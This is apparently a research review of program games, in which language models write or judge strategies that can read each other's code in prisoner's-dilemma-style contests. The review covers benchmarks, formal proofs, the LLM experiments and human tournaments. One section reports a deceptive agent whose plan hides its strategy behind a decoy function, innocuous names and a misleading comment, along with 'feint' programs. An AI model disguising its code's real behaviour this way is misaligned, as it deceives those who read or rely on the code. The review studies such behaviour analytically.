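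*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 models could tell if two programs were equivalent, using 2,400 pairs in four languages. Half of the pairs are equivalent, so guessing gives 50%, whereas SPARC has no such baseline. The best model, o3-mini, scored 78.0%. The best score was 91.2% when the equivalent programs differed only in their variable names, but the best scores in the two hardest categories were 62.3% and 68.8%. Step-by-step prompts barely helped. The models date from early 2025, and later reasoning models may well do better.

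The models' errors tended to be in calling equivalent programs different when one was a substantial rewrite of the other. A program that cooperated only with its equivalents would therefore recognise a copy with new variable names fairly reliably, but it would often defect against an ally that had written the same rule from scratch. Such errors miss chances to cooperate but don't let a defector exploit the program. To exploit it, an opponent would need a program that looks equivalent but behaves differently in the one case that matters. Miceli Barone and colleagues trained their generator to write programs of this kind.

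### Proof instead of prediction

A proof removes the risk of a wrong prediction. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove how a set of programs play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. The project produced about 159,000 lines in around two months. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of them, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove.

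Duclaux and colleagues didn't have to trust the agents' reasoning, because a small program at the core of Lean checks every step and rejects any proof that contains a mistake. A language model that writes a bad proof only has to try again, whereas one that misreads an opponent during a game can make its player lose. People still have to check that the definitions describe the game they have in mind. Duclaux and colleagues kept this part small by adding only ten definitions to an existing library of mathematical logic.

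The approach settled questions that experts had left open or got wrong. Critch and colleagues didn't know what happens when a proof-searching cooperator meets its mirror image, a program that defects if it can prove that the opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues answer this for their proof system with a symmetry argument. In that system, "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable symbols, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions when they meet. The proof-searching cooperator never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while its mirror image cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues also refute a worked example that Critch and colleagues had published.

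They prove the outcomes of 34 of the 36 possible pairings among the eight programs in their main analysis, counting each program against itself. The other two depend on the open problem, mentioned earlier, about the length of a proof that a search has failed. This problem can arise even when a program's behaviour is obvious to a reader. One program in their library cooperates unless the opponent's text exactly matches that of the mirror-image program. It will cooperate with the proof-searching cooperator, but only after its own search for a match has failed, so the proof-searching cooperator may be unable to prove this within its limit and may defect. A language model that predicted cooperation without a proof would be right here, but it would have no guarantee of being right in other cases.

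These results also don't carry over easily to the kind of code in SPARC. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their programs in a small language designed for the purpose, and they proved the outcomes in advance, outside the game. Python has no official mathematical definition of what its programs do. Miceli Barone and colleagues note that even in languages that have one, experts find it hard to prove that two substantial programs are equivalent. A player could make its program easier to trust by writing it in a restricted language and attaching a proof of how it behaves, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether programs written by language models could meet such a standard. Strategies in ordinary language are even further from meeting it, because researchers can check whether several models agree about what such a strategy will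 do, but have no code to prove anything about.

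## Experiments in which language models write programs against each other

A player in a program game has to write its own program as well as judge the opponent's. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write Python programs against each other and revise them over ten meta-rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and came to rely on variants of tit for tat. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. The models could write working strategies and adapt them, but the experiment gives little evidence that the programs cooperated because they read each other's code.

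### How the games worked

Both players were Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In each meta-round, the model studied the opponent's previous program, wrote a strategy in English and then turned it into a Python function.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the function received the current source code of both programs and both players' moves so far in the match. It returned "C" or "D" for the next round.

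A match lasted ten rounds, so two programs that always cooperated would get 30 points each, and two that always defected would get 10. Each run had ten meta-rounds, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did ten runs for each pairing of agents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move at the same time on a small grid whose edges wrap around. The grid always holds one red coin and one blue coin, and a coin reappears at a random place when a player takes it. A player gets 1 point for taking either coin but loses 2 points when the opponent takes the coin of the player's colour, so taking the opponent's coin lowers the combined score by 1. The researchers expected this game to require more original strategies than the prisoner's dilemma, since models have probably seen many strategies for that game in training.

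They gave Kimi K2 one of three objectives:

| Agent | Objective |
|---|---|
| **Plain** | Maximise its score, and defend against attempts to reduce it |
| **Cooperative** | Maximise its score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but defend against exploitation |
| **Deceptive** | Maximise its score, and consider misleading the opponent where this helps |

The deceptive objective also included a reminder that the opponent would see the agent's code in later meta-rounds. The other two objectives did not, so the reminder, rather than the permission to deceive, could have caused some of the differences between the agents.

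### Payoffs

All three types generally earned most when they played against cooperative agents. Plain and deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones to some extent, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the amount as moderate. Plain agents did best in the Coin Game, while in the prisoner's dilemma the results varied from pairing to pairing. Deceptive agents didn't substantially outperform their opponents in either game. (The study shows the payoffs in a chart and doesn't print the figures.)

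You would expect moderate exploitation if cooperative agents submitted something like tit for tat. In a ten-round match between a program that always defects and tit for tat, the defector gets 14 points and tit for tat gets 9. No opponent can beat tit for tat by more than 5 points, because tit for tat defects in the round after each defection. Cooperative agents could therefore limit their losses without reading their opponents' code.

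### Types of strategy

To find out how the agents adapted, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had GPT-4o compare each program with the opponent's program from the previous meta-round. GPT-4o looked for five features:

| Feature | Meaning | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent development** | Shows no reaction to the opponent's last program | 9.9% of responses after the first meta-round |
| **Counter-measure** | Defends against the opponent's last program | The main feature of cooperative agents |
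| **Exploitation attempt** | Targets a weakness in the opponent's last program | Most common among deceptive agents |
| **Direct imitation** | Copies the opponent's core logic | Occasional, mainly among cooperative agents |
| **Feint** | Seems designed mainly to mislead | Frequent only among deceptive agents |

Plain agents mixed counter-measures with exploitation attempts. The pattern was similar in both games.

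The low share of independent development suggests that the model took the opponent's previous program into account. The other labels are harder to interpret, because GPT-4o also read the English plans, which the opponents never saw. A feint is easy to identify when the plan describes the trick, but the plan doesn't show that the trick fooled anyone or even that the code included it.

### A deceptive program

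Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print in full the plan and program that one deceptive agent wrote for the ninth meta-round of a Coin Game. The deceptive agent was the blue player, and a plain agent was the red player.

The plan starts with an analysis of red's previous program. Kimi K2 concluded that it made no random choices and simply walked towards whichever coin its rules favoured. Red's program looked at blue's code only to check whether that code accounted for the wrap-around edges, which Kimi K2 called "a meaningless flag".

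Blue's new program was supposed to exploit this predictability by looking one step ahead. For each move blue could make, it would predict red's move and subtract red's gain from blue's. It would then choose the move with the largest difference. Kimi K2's plan also called for disguising this calculation with a decoy function that looked like a simple rule for chasing coins, harmless names for the functions that did the calculation, and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

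Most of this disguise is missing from the finished program. It has no decoy function, and it has no comments because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's coding instructions forbade them. The ban on comments may have made deception harder in general, since Lam and colleagues found that misleading comments make models worse at predicting code.

The look-ahead has no effect either. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner present the program as a one-step minimax algorithm, which chooses a move by taking into account the opponent's best reply. But the function that predicts where red will go receives blue's new position and never uses it. The prediction is the same for every move blue considers, so the program subtracts the same number from every option, which can't change which one is best. The program takes red's coin if that coin is one step away, otherwise takes its own coin if that one is one step away, and otherwise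 makes the first move on its list.

The program is also written to get ahead of red, although its instructions were to maximise its own score. Either coin would add 1 to blue's score, but the program assigns red's coin a value of 2 because taking it hurts red. Two players who care only about their lead have nothing to gain from cooperating, because one player's lead is the other's deficit.

Finally, the program receives red's current code but doesn't use it, and relies only on what Kimi K2 had learned from red's previous program. One example can't show how often such mistakes occurred, but it shows why a judge that reads the plan alongside the code might credit a program with a strategy it doesn't carry out.

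### Reading less and less code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much each program used its opponent's code by tracing that input through the program's variables, function calls and conditions. This measure, which they call the Opponent Script Access Score, was highest in the first meta-round of both games and then dropped sharply.

The timing makes sense because the model has no earlier program to study in the first meta-round, so its own program has to do any analysis of the opponent's code during play. From the second meta-round on, the model can read the opponent's old program while planning and write a response to it, which is easier than writing a program that can analyse unfamiliar code by itself.

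The score measures access to the code, and a program can access code without learning much from it. Red's check for wrap-around edges would presumably have raised its score, although the check gave it no useful information. The instructions may also have discouraged deeper analysis. According to them, programs could examine the opponent's code with *ast*, a standard Python tool that breaks code into its parts. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the list of allowed modules included only *random*, *math* and *re*, and the model could not import others. A model that followed the list literally would have had to search the code as plain text.

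Two measures of program complexity fell over the meta-rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and rose in the other game. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, so each additional "if" normally raises it. Halstead effort uses the number and variety of a program's operations, and of the values they act on, to estimate how hard the program is to understand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner explain that agents in the prisoner's dilemma found simple versions of tit for tat to be nearly optimal and dropped the code that analysed the opponent's program.

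In the Coin Game, both measures rose as programs included more reasoning about positions and movement, then fell slightly in the last meta-round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call this fall an end effect. However, the Coin Game prompt they print gives only the number of the current meta-round, whereas the prisoner's dilemma prompt also gives the total. If the model had no other information about the total, it couldn't have known that the Coin Game was about to end.

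Relying on an opponent's old program is risky because the opponent can submit a harmless program in one meta-round and a defector in the next. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat keeps the damage small, so agents have little reason to check the current code. In a one-round game, a program that hadn't checked would have no later round in which to respond to a defection.

### Reciprocity is enough

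Under the rules described in the first section, reciprocity within a match or the threat of punishment in the next meta-round can sustain cooperation even if the programs never read each other. This is the main objection to treating the study as evidence about program equilibrium.

The known length of the match offers a way to separate these explanations. When two tit-for-tat programs play ten rounds, each gets 30. If one is changed to defect in round ten, it gets 32 and the other gets 27. Either player can therefore gain by adding a final defection, so two tit-for-tat programs are not a program equilibrium in a ten-round match.

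Reading the opponent's code could remove this temptation. If a program found that its opponent planned to defect in round ten and defected in that round too, the opponent would get 28 instead of 32, less than the 30 it would get if both cooperated throughout. The threat of punishment in the next meta-round could have the same effect, except in the tenth meta-round, which the players know is the last. The tenth round of the tenth meta-round is therefore effectively a one-round program game. If programs cooperated in that round only when they could read each other's code, this would be good evidence that transparency mattered. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report average payoffs but not how often programs cooperated in each round.

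They also tested a looser version of the exact-copy rule, in which programs were supposed to cooperate if their code was similar. DeepSeek-V3 wrote two programs independently, using tools such as keyword searches to compare them, and the programs played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, they cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated 305 times out of 306.

Those figures imply that 57 of the 58 defections came either in the opening round or after someone had defected. Most pairs therefore probably cooperated almost throughout, while a few hardly cooperated at all. But the instructions also recommended considering cooperation at the start and suggested tit for tat as a fallback. Tit for tat also keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation, so the 305 out of 306 doesn't show that similarity had any effect. A better test would pair the same programs with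 dissimilar ones and check whether cooperation falls.

Programs written by language models can cooperate almost perfectly without seeing each other's code. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in English for an ordinary prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. Each model wrote 25 strategies of each type for every style of prompt. GPT-4o then turned the strategies into Python programs that could respond only to past moves. Unlike Kimi K2, the models didn't revise their strategies after playing.

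This table gives the first-named strategy's average payoff per round with the standard prompt, on the same scale as before.

| Pairing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative against cooperative** | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| **Neutral against neutral** | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| **Aggressive against cooperative** | 2.09 | 1.42 |
| **Cooperative against aggressive** | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| **Aggressive against aggressive** | 1.81 | 1.56 |

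For both models, cooperative strategies earned almost the full payoff of 3 against each other, and so did neutral ones. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned more than their cooperative opponents, but less than cooperative strategies earned against each other. Claude's aggressive strategies earned barely more than their cooperative opponents, and both did badly.

Whether the models would write aggressive strategies depended on how the game was described. Claude often refused when Willis and colleagues presented the game as a decision about whether to share findings with an academic colleague, but wrote the strategies after they changed the setting to commercial engineering.

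They also simulated populations of twelve players. At each step, a copy of one player replaced another chosen at random, and players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. If a third of the players were aggressive at first, they would take over the whole population about 33% of the time by chance alone. With the standard prompt, they took over in 14% of GPT-4o's populations and 4% of Claude's. When two thirds were aggressive at first, they took over in 66% of GPT-4o's populations and 36% of Claude's. Asking GPT-4o to criticise and improve its strategies raised the aggressive ones' payoff against cooperative strategies from 2.09 to 2.57.

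Mistakes make reciprocity less reliable. When each action had a 10% chance of being flipped, the payoff between cooperative strategies fell to 2.62 for GPT-4o and 2.07 for Claude. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can hide aggression, because a player can't tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. The opponent's source code might reveal the difference, so a noisy repeated game could show whether reading code adds anything to reciprocity. That is hard to see in a game where tit for tat already works almost perfectly.

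### What a one-round game would test

A simpler test would have each model submit one program for one round of the prisoner's dilemma, which rules out both reciprocity and later retaliation. Comparing it with a longer match, and with versions in which programs receive no code, would show where cooperation comes from:

| | Programs can't read each other | Programs can read each other |
|---|---|---|
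| **One round** | Defection always pays more | Conditional cooperation requires reading code |
| **Ten rounds** | Reciprocity can sustain cooperation | Reciprocity, reading code or both can sustain it |

Duclaux and colleagues note that mutual defection and conditional cooperation are both equilibria when programs can read each other. Only an experiment can therefore show which one language models would reach.

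A model might also cooperate in a one-round game because it is inclined to be nice. Without the hidden-code version, an experimenter could mistake this for a successful program equilibrium. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about how models behave in one-round games, although its models chose actions directly instead of writing programs. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, a small Qwen model and the older GPT-4o. The models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and were told to maximise their own points.

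In one-round games, all the models except GPT-4o defected consistently, in most cases 100% of the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the fourth. Reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini without reasoning and the Qwen model also defected.

If recent models almost always defect when they can't read each other, then frequent cooperation when they can would be hard to explain as a general tendency to cooperate. Their defection may not carry over to writing code, so the experiment would still need its own hidden-code version. Experimenters should also run each submitted program against one that always defects and against a reworded copy of its real opponent. A conditional cooperator should defect against the defector and cooperate with the reworded copy.

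Tewolde and colleagues also tested ways to make cooperation worthwhile. The next table gives the average payoff over the four games, rescaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection in which better-performing models became more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **One round, no additions** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
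| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Repeated play with changing partners and visible records** | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not calculated |
| **A mediator that can act for the players** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts with payments between players** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The mediator is the closest to a program game. Players can delegate their choice to a public plan that depends on who else delegates. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the plan could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other does better by delegating too than by defecting independently, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

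The models designed the mediators and voted on which one to use. In the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the mediators they proposed. Models can therefore often design a conditional commitment that works without repeated play. But a mediator only has to check whether a player has delegated, whereas a conditional cooperator has to work out what an unfamiliar program will do. Tewolde and colleagues leave open-source games to future work.

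A program could avoid this difficulty by asking a language model to analyse the opponent's code. Glass (2026) argues in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the program then adds little, and instead has a model interpret written strategies directly.

### Searching for a better program

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner say that their agents reach approximate program equilibria. Checking this would require searching for a replacement program that earns more against the opponent's current program. The agents revised their programs in every meta-round, but their opponents' programs were changing at the same time, so a high payoff doesn't show that no better program existed.

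Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed a more systematic search in *Code-Space Response Oracles*. The search starts with a collection containing one simple program. At each step, it plays the programs in the collection against each other and finds an equilibrium mixture of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then receives the source code of the programs in this mixture, or a summary of what they do, and writes a program to beat them. In one version, the model gets up to ten chances to improve a losing program. The search adds the new program to the collection and repeats the process 20 times. An earlier method by Bachrach and colleagues had a model write several candidates from the opponents' code and kept the best, without this cycle of feedback.

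Hennes and colleagues tested the method in rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws against 43 human-written programs. The table shows the average score against these programs and the loss to the most damaging one.

| Method | Average score | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads code and revises losing programs** | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| **Reads summaries and revises losing programs** | 99.3 | 31.6 |
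| **Reads summaries and writes one attempt** | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| **Evolves programs over many attempts** | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| **Trains neural networks instead** | −108.9 | 423.2 |

All the methods that used a language model did much better than the neural networks on both measures. The evolutionary version had the smallest worst loss but a low average score, which fits its design, since it was meant to perform well against strong opponents instead of exploiting weak ones. Each method was run only five times, so the differences in worst loss are too uncertain to rank the versions that revise or evolve their programs.

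Rock-paper-scissors can't test cooperation, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* tested its repeated best-response method only on games with the opposite limitation, in which both players had the same goal. The finished programs don't read each other in either study.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that future work combine open-source games with this type of search. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the programs would also have to receive each other's code during play. The search could then find profitable deviations that the agents in the repeated games might have missed.

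A stronger search wouldn't necessarily lead to cooperation, though, because it would face the same ties as the best-response players discussed earlier. The payoffs give the model no reason to write the first conditional cooperator among defectors, or to keep the condition once every program cooperates. A language model might still write a conditional cooperator because it knows about such programs from its training data. The experiment would have to measure how often models do this on the first attempt and whether they keep the condition in later revisions.

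## Open tournaments with visible programs and visible written strategies

People have already played the one-round program game described in the last section. In 2013 Alex Mennen invited fellow members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, to submit programs for a prisoner's dilemma in which the programs could read each other's code. Programs that mostly defected did best. A follow-up tournament in 2014 gave programs a safer way to simulate their opponents and produced far more cooperation, but its matches lasted 100 rounds. In August 2026 Glass published a tournament in which the entries are short written strategies that a language model carries out.

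### The 2013 tournament

Each entry was a function in Scheme, a programming language that makes it easy for one program to run another or take it apart. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". Each pair of programs played a single round, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating therefore always cost a player 1 point and gave the opponent 2. A program that crashed or ran out of time got only what a cooperator would have got, while its opponent got what it would have got against a defector. Entrants could submit only one program each and couldn't copy each other's code, which ruled out teams of exact copies. The highest total won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50. (Glass attributes the tournament to Benja Fallenstein, one of Barasz's co-authors, but Mennen ran it.)

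Three of the 21 entries always cooperated. Several others ran the opponent's program and responded to the result. One entry searched the opponent's code for words such as "eval" and "quine", which tend to appear in programs that run or reproduce code, and it came last with 20 points. Before the deadline, a forum member posted the design that Oesterheld later published as the grounded fair bot.

The top three programs in Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) played at random, without looking at the opponent's code. Margaret Sy's program won with 39 points by defecting 80% of the time. Two programs that cooperated half the time came second and third, with 38 and 36 points. If all 21 programs had cooperated with each other, each would have scored 40, one more than the winner.

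Luck mattered a great deal, because each pair met only once. The three unconditional cooperators behaved identically but scored 24, 26 and 28. Sy's program defected in 19 of its 20 games, three more than you would expect. One reader ran the whole tournament another 100 times, and the averages gave a different order:

| Entrant | What the program did | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
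| **Quinn** | Cooperated with unconditional cooperators, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| **selbram** | Tried to find opponents that simulated it properly, but always defected | 34 | 36.2 |
| **Margaret Sy** | Defected 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| **BloodyShrimp** | Simulated the opponent, with a trick for exploiting other simulators | 34 | 34.4 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Cooperated half the time | 36 | 32.5 |
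| **rpglover64** | Cooperated half the time | 38 | 32.0 |

Glass cites the official result as a sign of how thoroughly attempts at analysis failed. The reruns only partly support this. Random play took the top three places by luck, and a program that simulated its opponents averaged more than either of the programs that cooperated half the time. Defection still did well in the reruns. The two best programs defected against nearly everyone, and Sy's usually did too.

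### Why reading the code didn't help

Very little of the code reading was ordinary program analysis. One entrant started to build a program that would look for a condition followed by "cooperate" near the top of the opponent's code, and publicly asked the others to write their programs that way. Another wondered whether a program could fool it by first redefining Scheme's equality test, so that a condition that looked always true was always false. The analyser could handle this trick, but it would still have had to work out whether the condition held, which is hardly easier than predicting the opponent's move. Its designer came to prefer simulation.

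Simulation can also mislead, as selbram points out in the discussion of *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, because a random program can cooperate when an opponent simulates it and then defect in the real game. Sy's score implies that 10 of the 19 programs it defected against cooperated with it. Some of those always cooperated or chose at random, but a single simulation of Sy had a 20% chance of showing cooperation.

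Running an opponent's code was also risky. Quinn's nine-second wait was a trap, since an opponent that ran the program twice would exceed the ten-second limit and score 0 instead of 1. The trap didn't directly raise Quinn's score, but it could lower a rival's, which helped because only the highest total won. Entrants also made mistakes. nshepperd designed a conditional cooperator, but it crashed whenever it simulated a program that used Scheme's *eval* function to run other code, and those programs were the most likely to respond to cooperation. Another entrant, HonoreDB, found bugs shortly before submitting and cut out much of the program.

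Those who did write sophisticated programs found few others to cooperate with. One entrant, selbram, had expected many more programs to simulate their opponents and cooperate with each other. No opponent passed the test selbram's program used to decide whether to cooperate, so it never did. It did well because other programs cooperated with it anyway. Its official score implies that there were seven of these, and a commenter who checked them found that five would always have cooperated, even with a program that always defected.

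Another commenter thought that the serious entrants had prepared for opponents as sophisticated as themselves and neglected the simple ones. BloodyShrimp mostly agreed, but added that some programs were designed not to exploit simple opponents so that they could fool complicated ones. Quinn's program gave up 3 points by cooperating with the three unconditional cooperators, which was meant to make it look trustworthy to programs that tested for this.

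The scores imply that programs cooperated in about 47% of moves. Roughly two fifths of this cooperation came from the three unconditional cooperators and the three random programs at the top of the official results, so the overall rate is weak evidence of conditional cooperation. The tournament also allowed no revision, so it shows only what a small group of hobbyists wrote at a first attempt, many of them in an unfamiliar language. Several commenters expected random programs to do badly in a second edition, since such programs are easy to recognise and safe to defect against.

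### Simulation as a built-in operation

The 2014 tournament removed some of these dangers. Its organiser, the LessWrong user tetronian2, switched to the language Haskell and let programs run each other without seeing each other's source code. A program could make up a history of play, run its opponent from that point with a time limit, and see what the opponent would do. Haskell also made it easy to restrict what else a program could do.

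The programs played matches of 100 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After every program had met every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest played again until one program remained or the leaders tied. The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times with 11 programs. In 963 runs, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot reached the end, cooperated with each other throughout and tied. A fourth program, TatForTit, won 32 runs alone. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared the other five, so they tied for first place overall.

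All three programs in the usual final used simulation to check whether the opponent would punish a defection. This matters most near the end of a match, where tit for tat can no longer retaliate. After the tournament, CheeseBot's author described a short rule that solves the problem:

- If either player has ever defected, defect.
- In round 98, simulate the opponent's moves in rounds 99 and 100, assuming mutual cooperation until then. If it would defect in either, or the simulation runs out of time, defect.
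- Otherwise, cooperate.

An opponent that plans to defect in one of the last two rounds gets at most 3 points from the last three rounds. Cooperating in all three would earn it 9, and defecting in round 98 would earn it 7. Two copies of this program are therefore in equilibrium, unlike two copies of tit for tat. The last section looked for this use of an opponent's code in the experiments of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, but here the program runs the code without seeing it.

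Most of the cooperation in 2014 would probably have happened without simulation, though. An entry called SimHatingTitForTat never simulated its opponents. It played tit for tat and defected permanently against any opponent that departed from tit for tat. It had the second-highest average score in the first stage, after CheeseBot. DavidMonRoBot's author thought that plain tit for tat would have done about as well. Sophistication alone wasn't much of an advantage either. A program called Pip used almost 500 lines of code to classify its opponents and never survived the first stage.

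The elimination format also rewarded damage to rivals, because a player could improve its chance of outlasting the others by giving up some points to make a rival lose more. CheeseBot's author noticed that TatForTit had defected against CheeseBot three rounds from the end of a match, giving up 2 points to reduce CheeseBot's score by 5.

At first, the built-in simulator could give a program the wrong answer. One participant testing the tournament code found that when one simulation ran inside another, their time limits interfered. Another participant objected that the game no longer tested program equilibrium, because running a program reveals much less than reading it. The organiser conceded that this was probably right. For instance, no entry could have used the exact-copy rule, because none could see its opponent's text to compare with its own.

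### Written strategies and a judge

Glass, by contrast, makes everything readable. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each player submits a short written strategy. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and can either share them equally or take them all. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, reads both texts, applies the dictator's strategy to the recipient's, and returns "share" or "take". The recipient has no move, but each pair also plays with the roles reversed.

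A player who receives v units gets a payoff of ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Thirty units are worth 3.43 and sixty are worth 4.11. Adding up the two roles gives the row player these payoffs:

| | Other player shares | Other player takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares** | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| **Takes** | 7.55 | 4.11 |

Despite its name, this game is a prisoner's dilemma. It is an unusually mild one, because sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much. The recipient's gain from cooperation was twice the cooperator's loss in Mennen's tournament and three times the loss in Hutter's experiments.

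The published analysis covers one tournament with nine strategies. Every strategy met every other and a copy of itself, in both roles.

| Strategy | When it shares | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | If the recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | If the recipient is cooperative but not "overly generous" | 59.01 |
| **Chivalry** | If the recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 |
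| **Conditional cooperator** | If the recipient follows a norm of reciprocity | 56.30 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | If the recipient seems kind or cooperative | 55.62 |
| **Universalizability** | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.62 |
| **Intelligence** | If the recipient's decisions depend on its opponent in a non-trivial way | 52.86 |
| **Generous** | Always | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | Never | 40.43 |

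Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Generous did badly because four strategies took from it. Mirror finished barely ahead of Cooperation coalition. The coalition saved 3.38 by sharing with five fewer strategies than Mirror did, but lost 3.43 because Chivalry did not share with it.

The judge seems to have applied the texts accurately where an internal check is possible. Chivalry is instructed to treat each player as that player would treat someone who always shares, and its nine decisions match how the nine strategies treated Generous, including the four that took. But these texts are far easier to interpret than the programs in SPARC, because the nine total only about 500 words.

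Glass also had two other models judge the same 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus on 78. Fable's safety filter blocked eight of the decisions that involved Chivalry, so Claude Opus 4.8 judged those instead. For all 81, at least two of the three judges supported the published decision.

The few disagreements could still have changed the ranking. Two of the five disputed decisions were whether Cooperation coalition should take from Anti-exploiter and Universalizability. Neither shares with Selfish, but the coalition's text defines excessive generosity broadly, and Opus decided that both fell under the definition. If Opus had chosen "share" in those two cases, with everything else unchanged, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability would have tied with Mirror for first place at 59.06, and the coalition would have fallen to 57.65, level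 with Chivalry. The 97% agreement is therefore enough to show that conditional strategies beat Generous and Selfish here, but not to rank the conditional strategies against each other.

### Whether to punish or protect unconditional cooperators

Conditional cooperators can drift into cooperating unconditionally, because the two strategies do equally well when no defectors are around. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both address this problem, but their solutions conflict.

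Members of the cooperation coalition take from unconditional cooperators because unconditional cooperators reward defectors. An unconditional cooperator therefore loses 3.43 for every coalition member it meets, which breaks the tie between the two strategies even when no defectors are left. The suspicious program of Barasz and colleagues has a similar effect.

Chivalry does not exploit unconditional cooperators, and it takes from any player that would. An exploiter gains 0.68 from each unconditional cooperator but loses 3.43 for each Chivalry player that withholds its share in response. The exploiter therefore gains overall only if there are more than about five unconditional cooperators for each Chivalry player.

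The coalition and Chivalry both share with Mirror and take from Selfish, but they disagree about most of the other strategies. The coalition takes from Chivalry because it classes Chivalry as too generous, and Chivalry takes from the coalition because the coalition exploits Generous. Glass suggests that first contact between civilisations could fail in this way, with each side following a nearly identical moral code and correctly seeing the other as violating its own.

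To see what selection would do, Glass updates a population repeatedly. A strategy's share in the next step is proportional to e^(βr), where r is its average payoff in the current population and β sets the strength of selection. At β = 20, the population settles into one of two states, depending on where it starts:

| | Punishing equilibrium | Protecting equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of 2,000 random starting points** | 79.6% | 20.4% |
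| **Main strategies** | Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, a third each | Mirror 30%, Chivalry 19%, and Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous 17% each |
| **Unconditional cooperators** | Almost extinct | Survive |

Nearly every encounter in either state ends with both players sharing, and total payoffs differ by only 0.3%. More starting points lead to the punishing equilibrium because the coalition earns slightly more than Chivalry in an evenly mixed population, 6.56 per opponent against 6.41. With selection this strong, that small lead makes the coalition about 20 times as common as Chivalry after one step. Chivalry wins only if it starts with a large advantage.

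Conditional cooperators take from Generous, so Chivalry takes from them and earns well from it. Starting with many conditional cooperators therefore helps Chivalry win, but none of them remain in the resulting equilibrium.

Glass also calculates that the protecting equilibrium is stable only if the recipient gains more than four times what the dictator loses by sharing. With this payoff formula, that requires at least about 26 units to divide. The equilibrium would disappear at the ratio of two in Mennen's tournament. If each unit were worth the same as the last, two players who shared would do no better than two who took.

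Glass tested which strategy is best for authors who want to maximise total welfare, assuming that they make up between 5% and 50% of all authors and all choose the same strategy, while the others adapt. Cooperation coalition ranked first of the nine choices, with Chivalry and Mirror almost level. Generous ranked eighth at every size of group, ahead of only Selfish, because its presence encourages self-interested authors to exploit it.

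### How much of the cooperation comes from the judge

Mirror shares if the other player would share with it. When two copies of Mirror meet, this instruction is consistent with both sharing or both taking, and the text doesn't determine which happens. Grounded fair bots and proof-searching programs are designed to resolve this circularity, whereas the Open-Strategy Dictator Game relies on the judge to resolve it.

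Glass prints the judge's reasoning for Mirror's encounter with Universalizability. To predict what Universalizability would do, Opus had to imagine a population of Mirrors and ask whether they would share with each other. It decided they would, comparing Mirror to tit for tat and calling the strategy "cooperative in nature". Unlike Mirror, however, tit for tat has a rule to cooperate in the first round.

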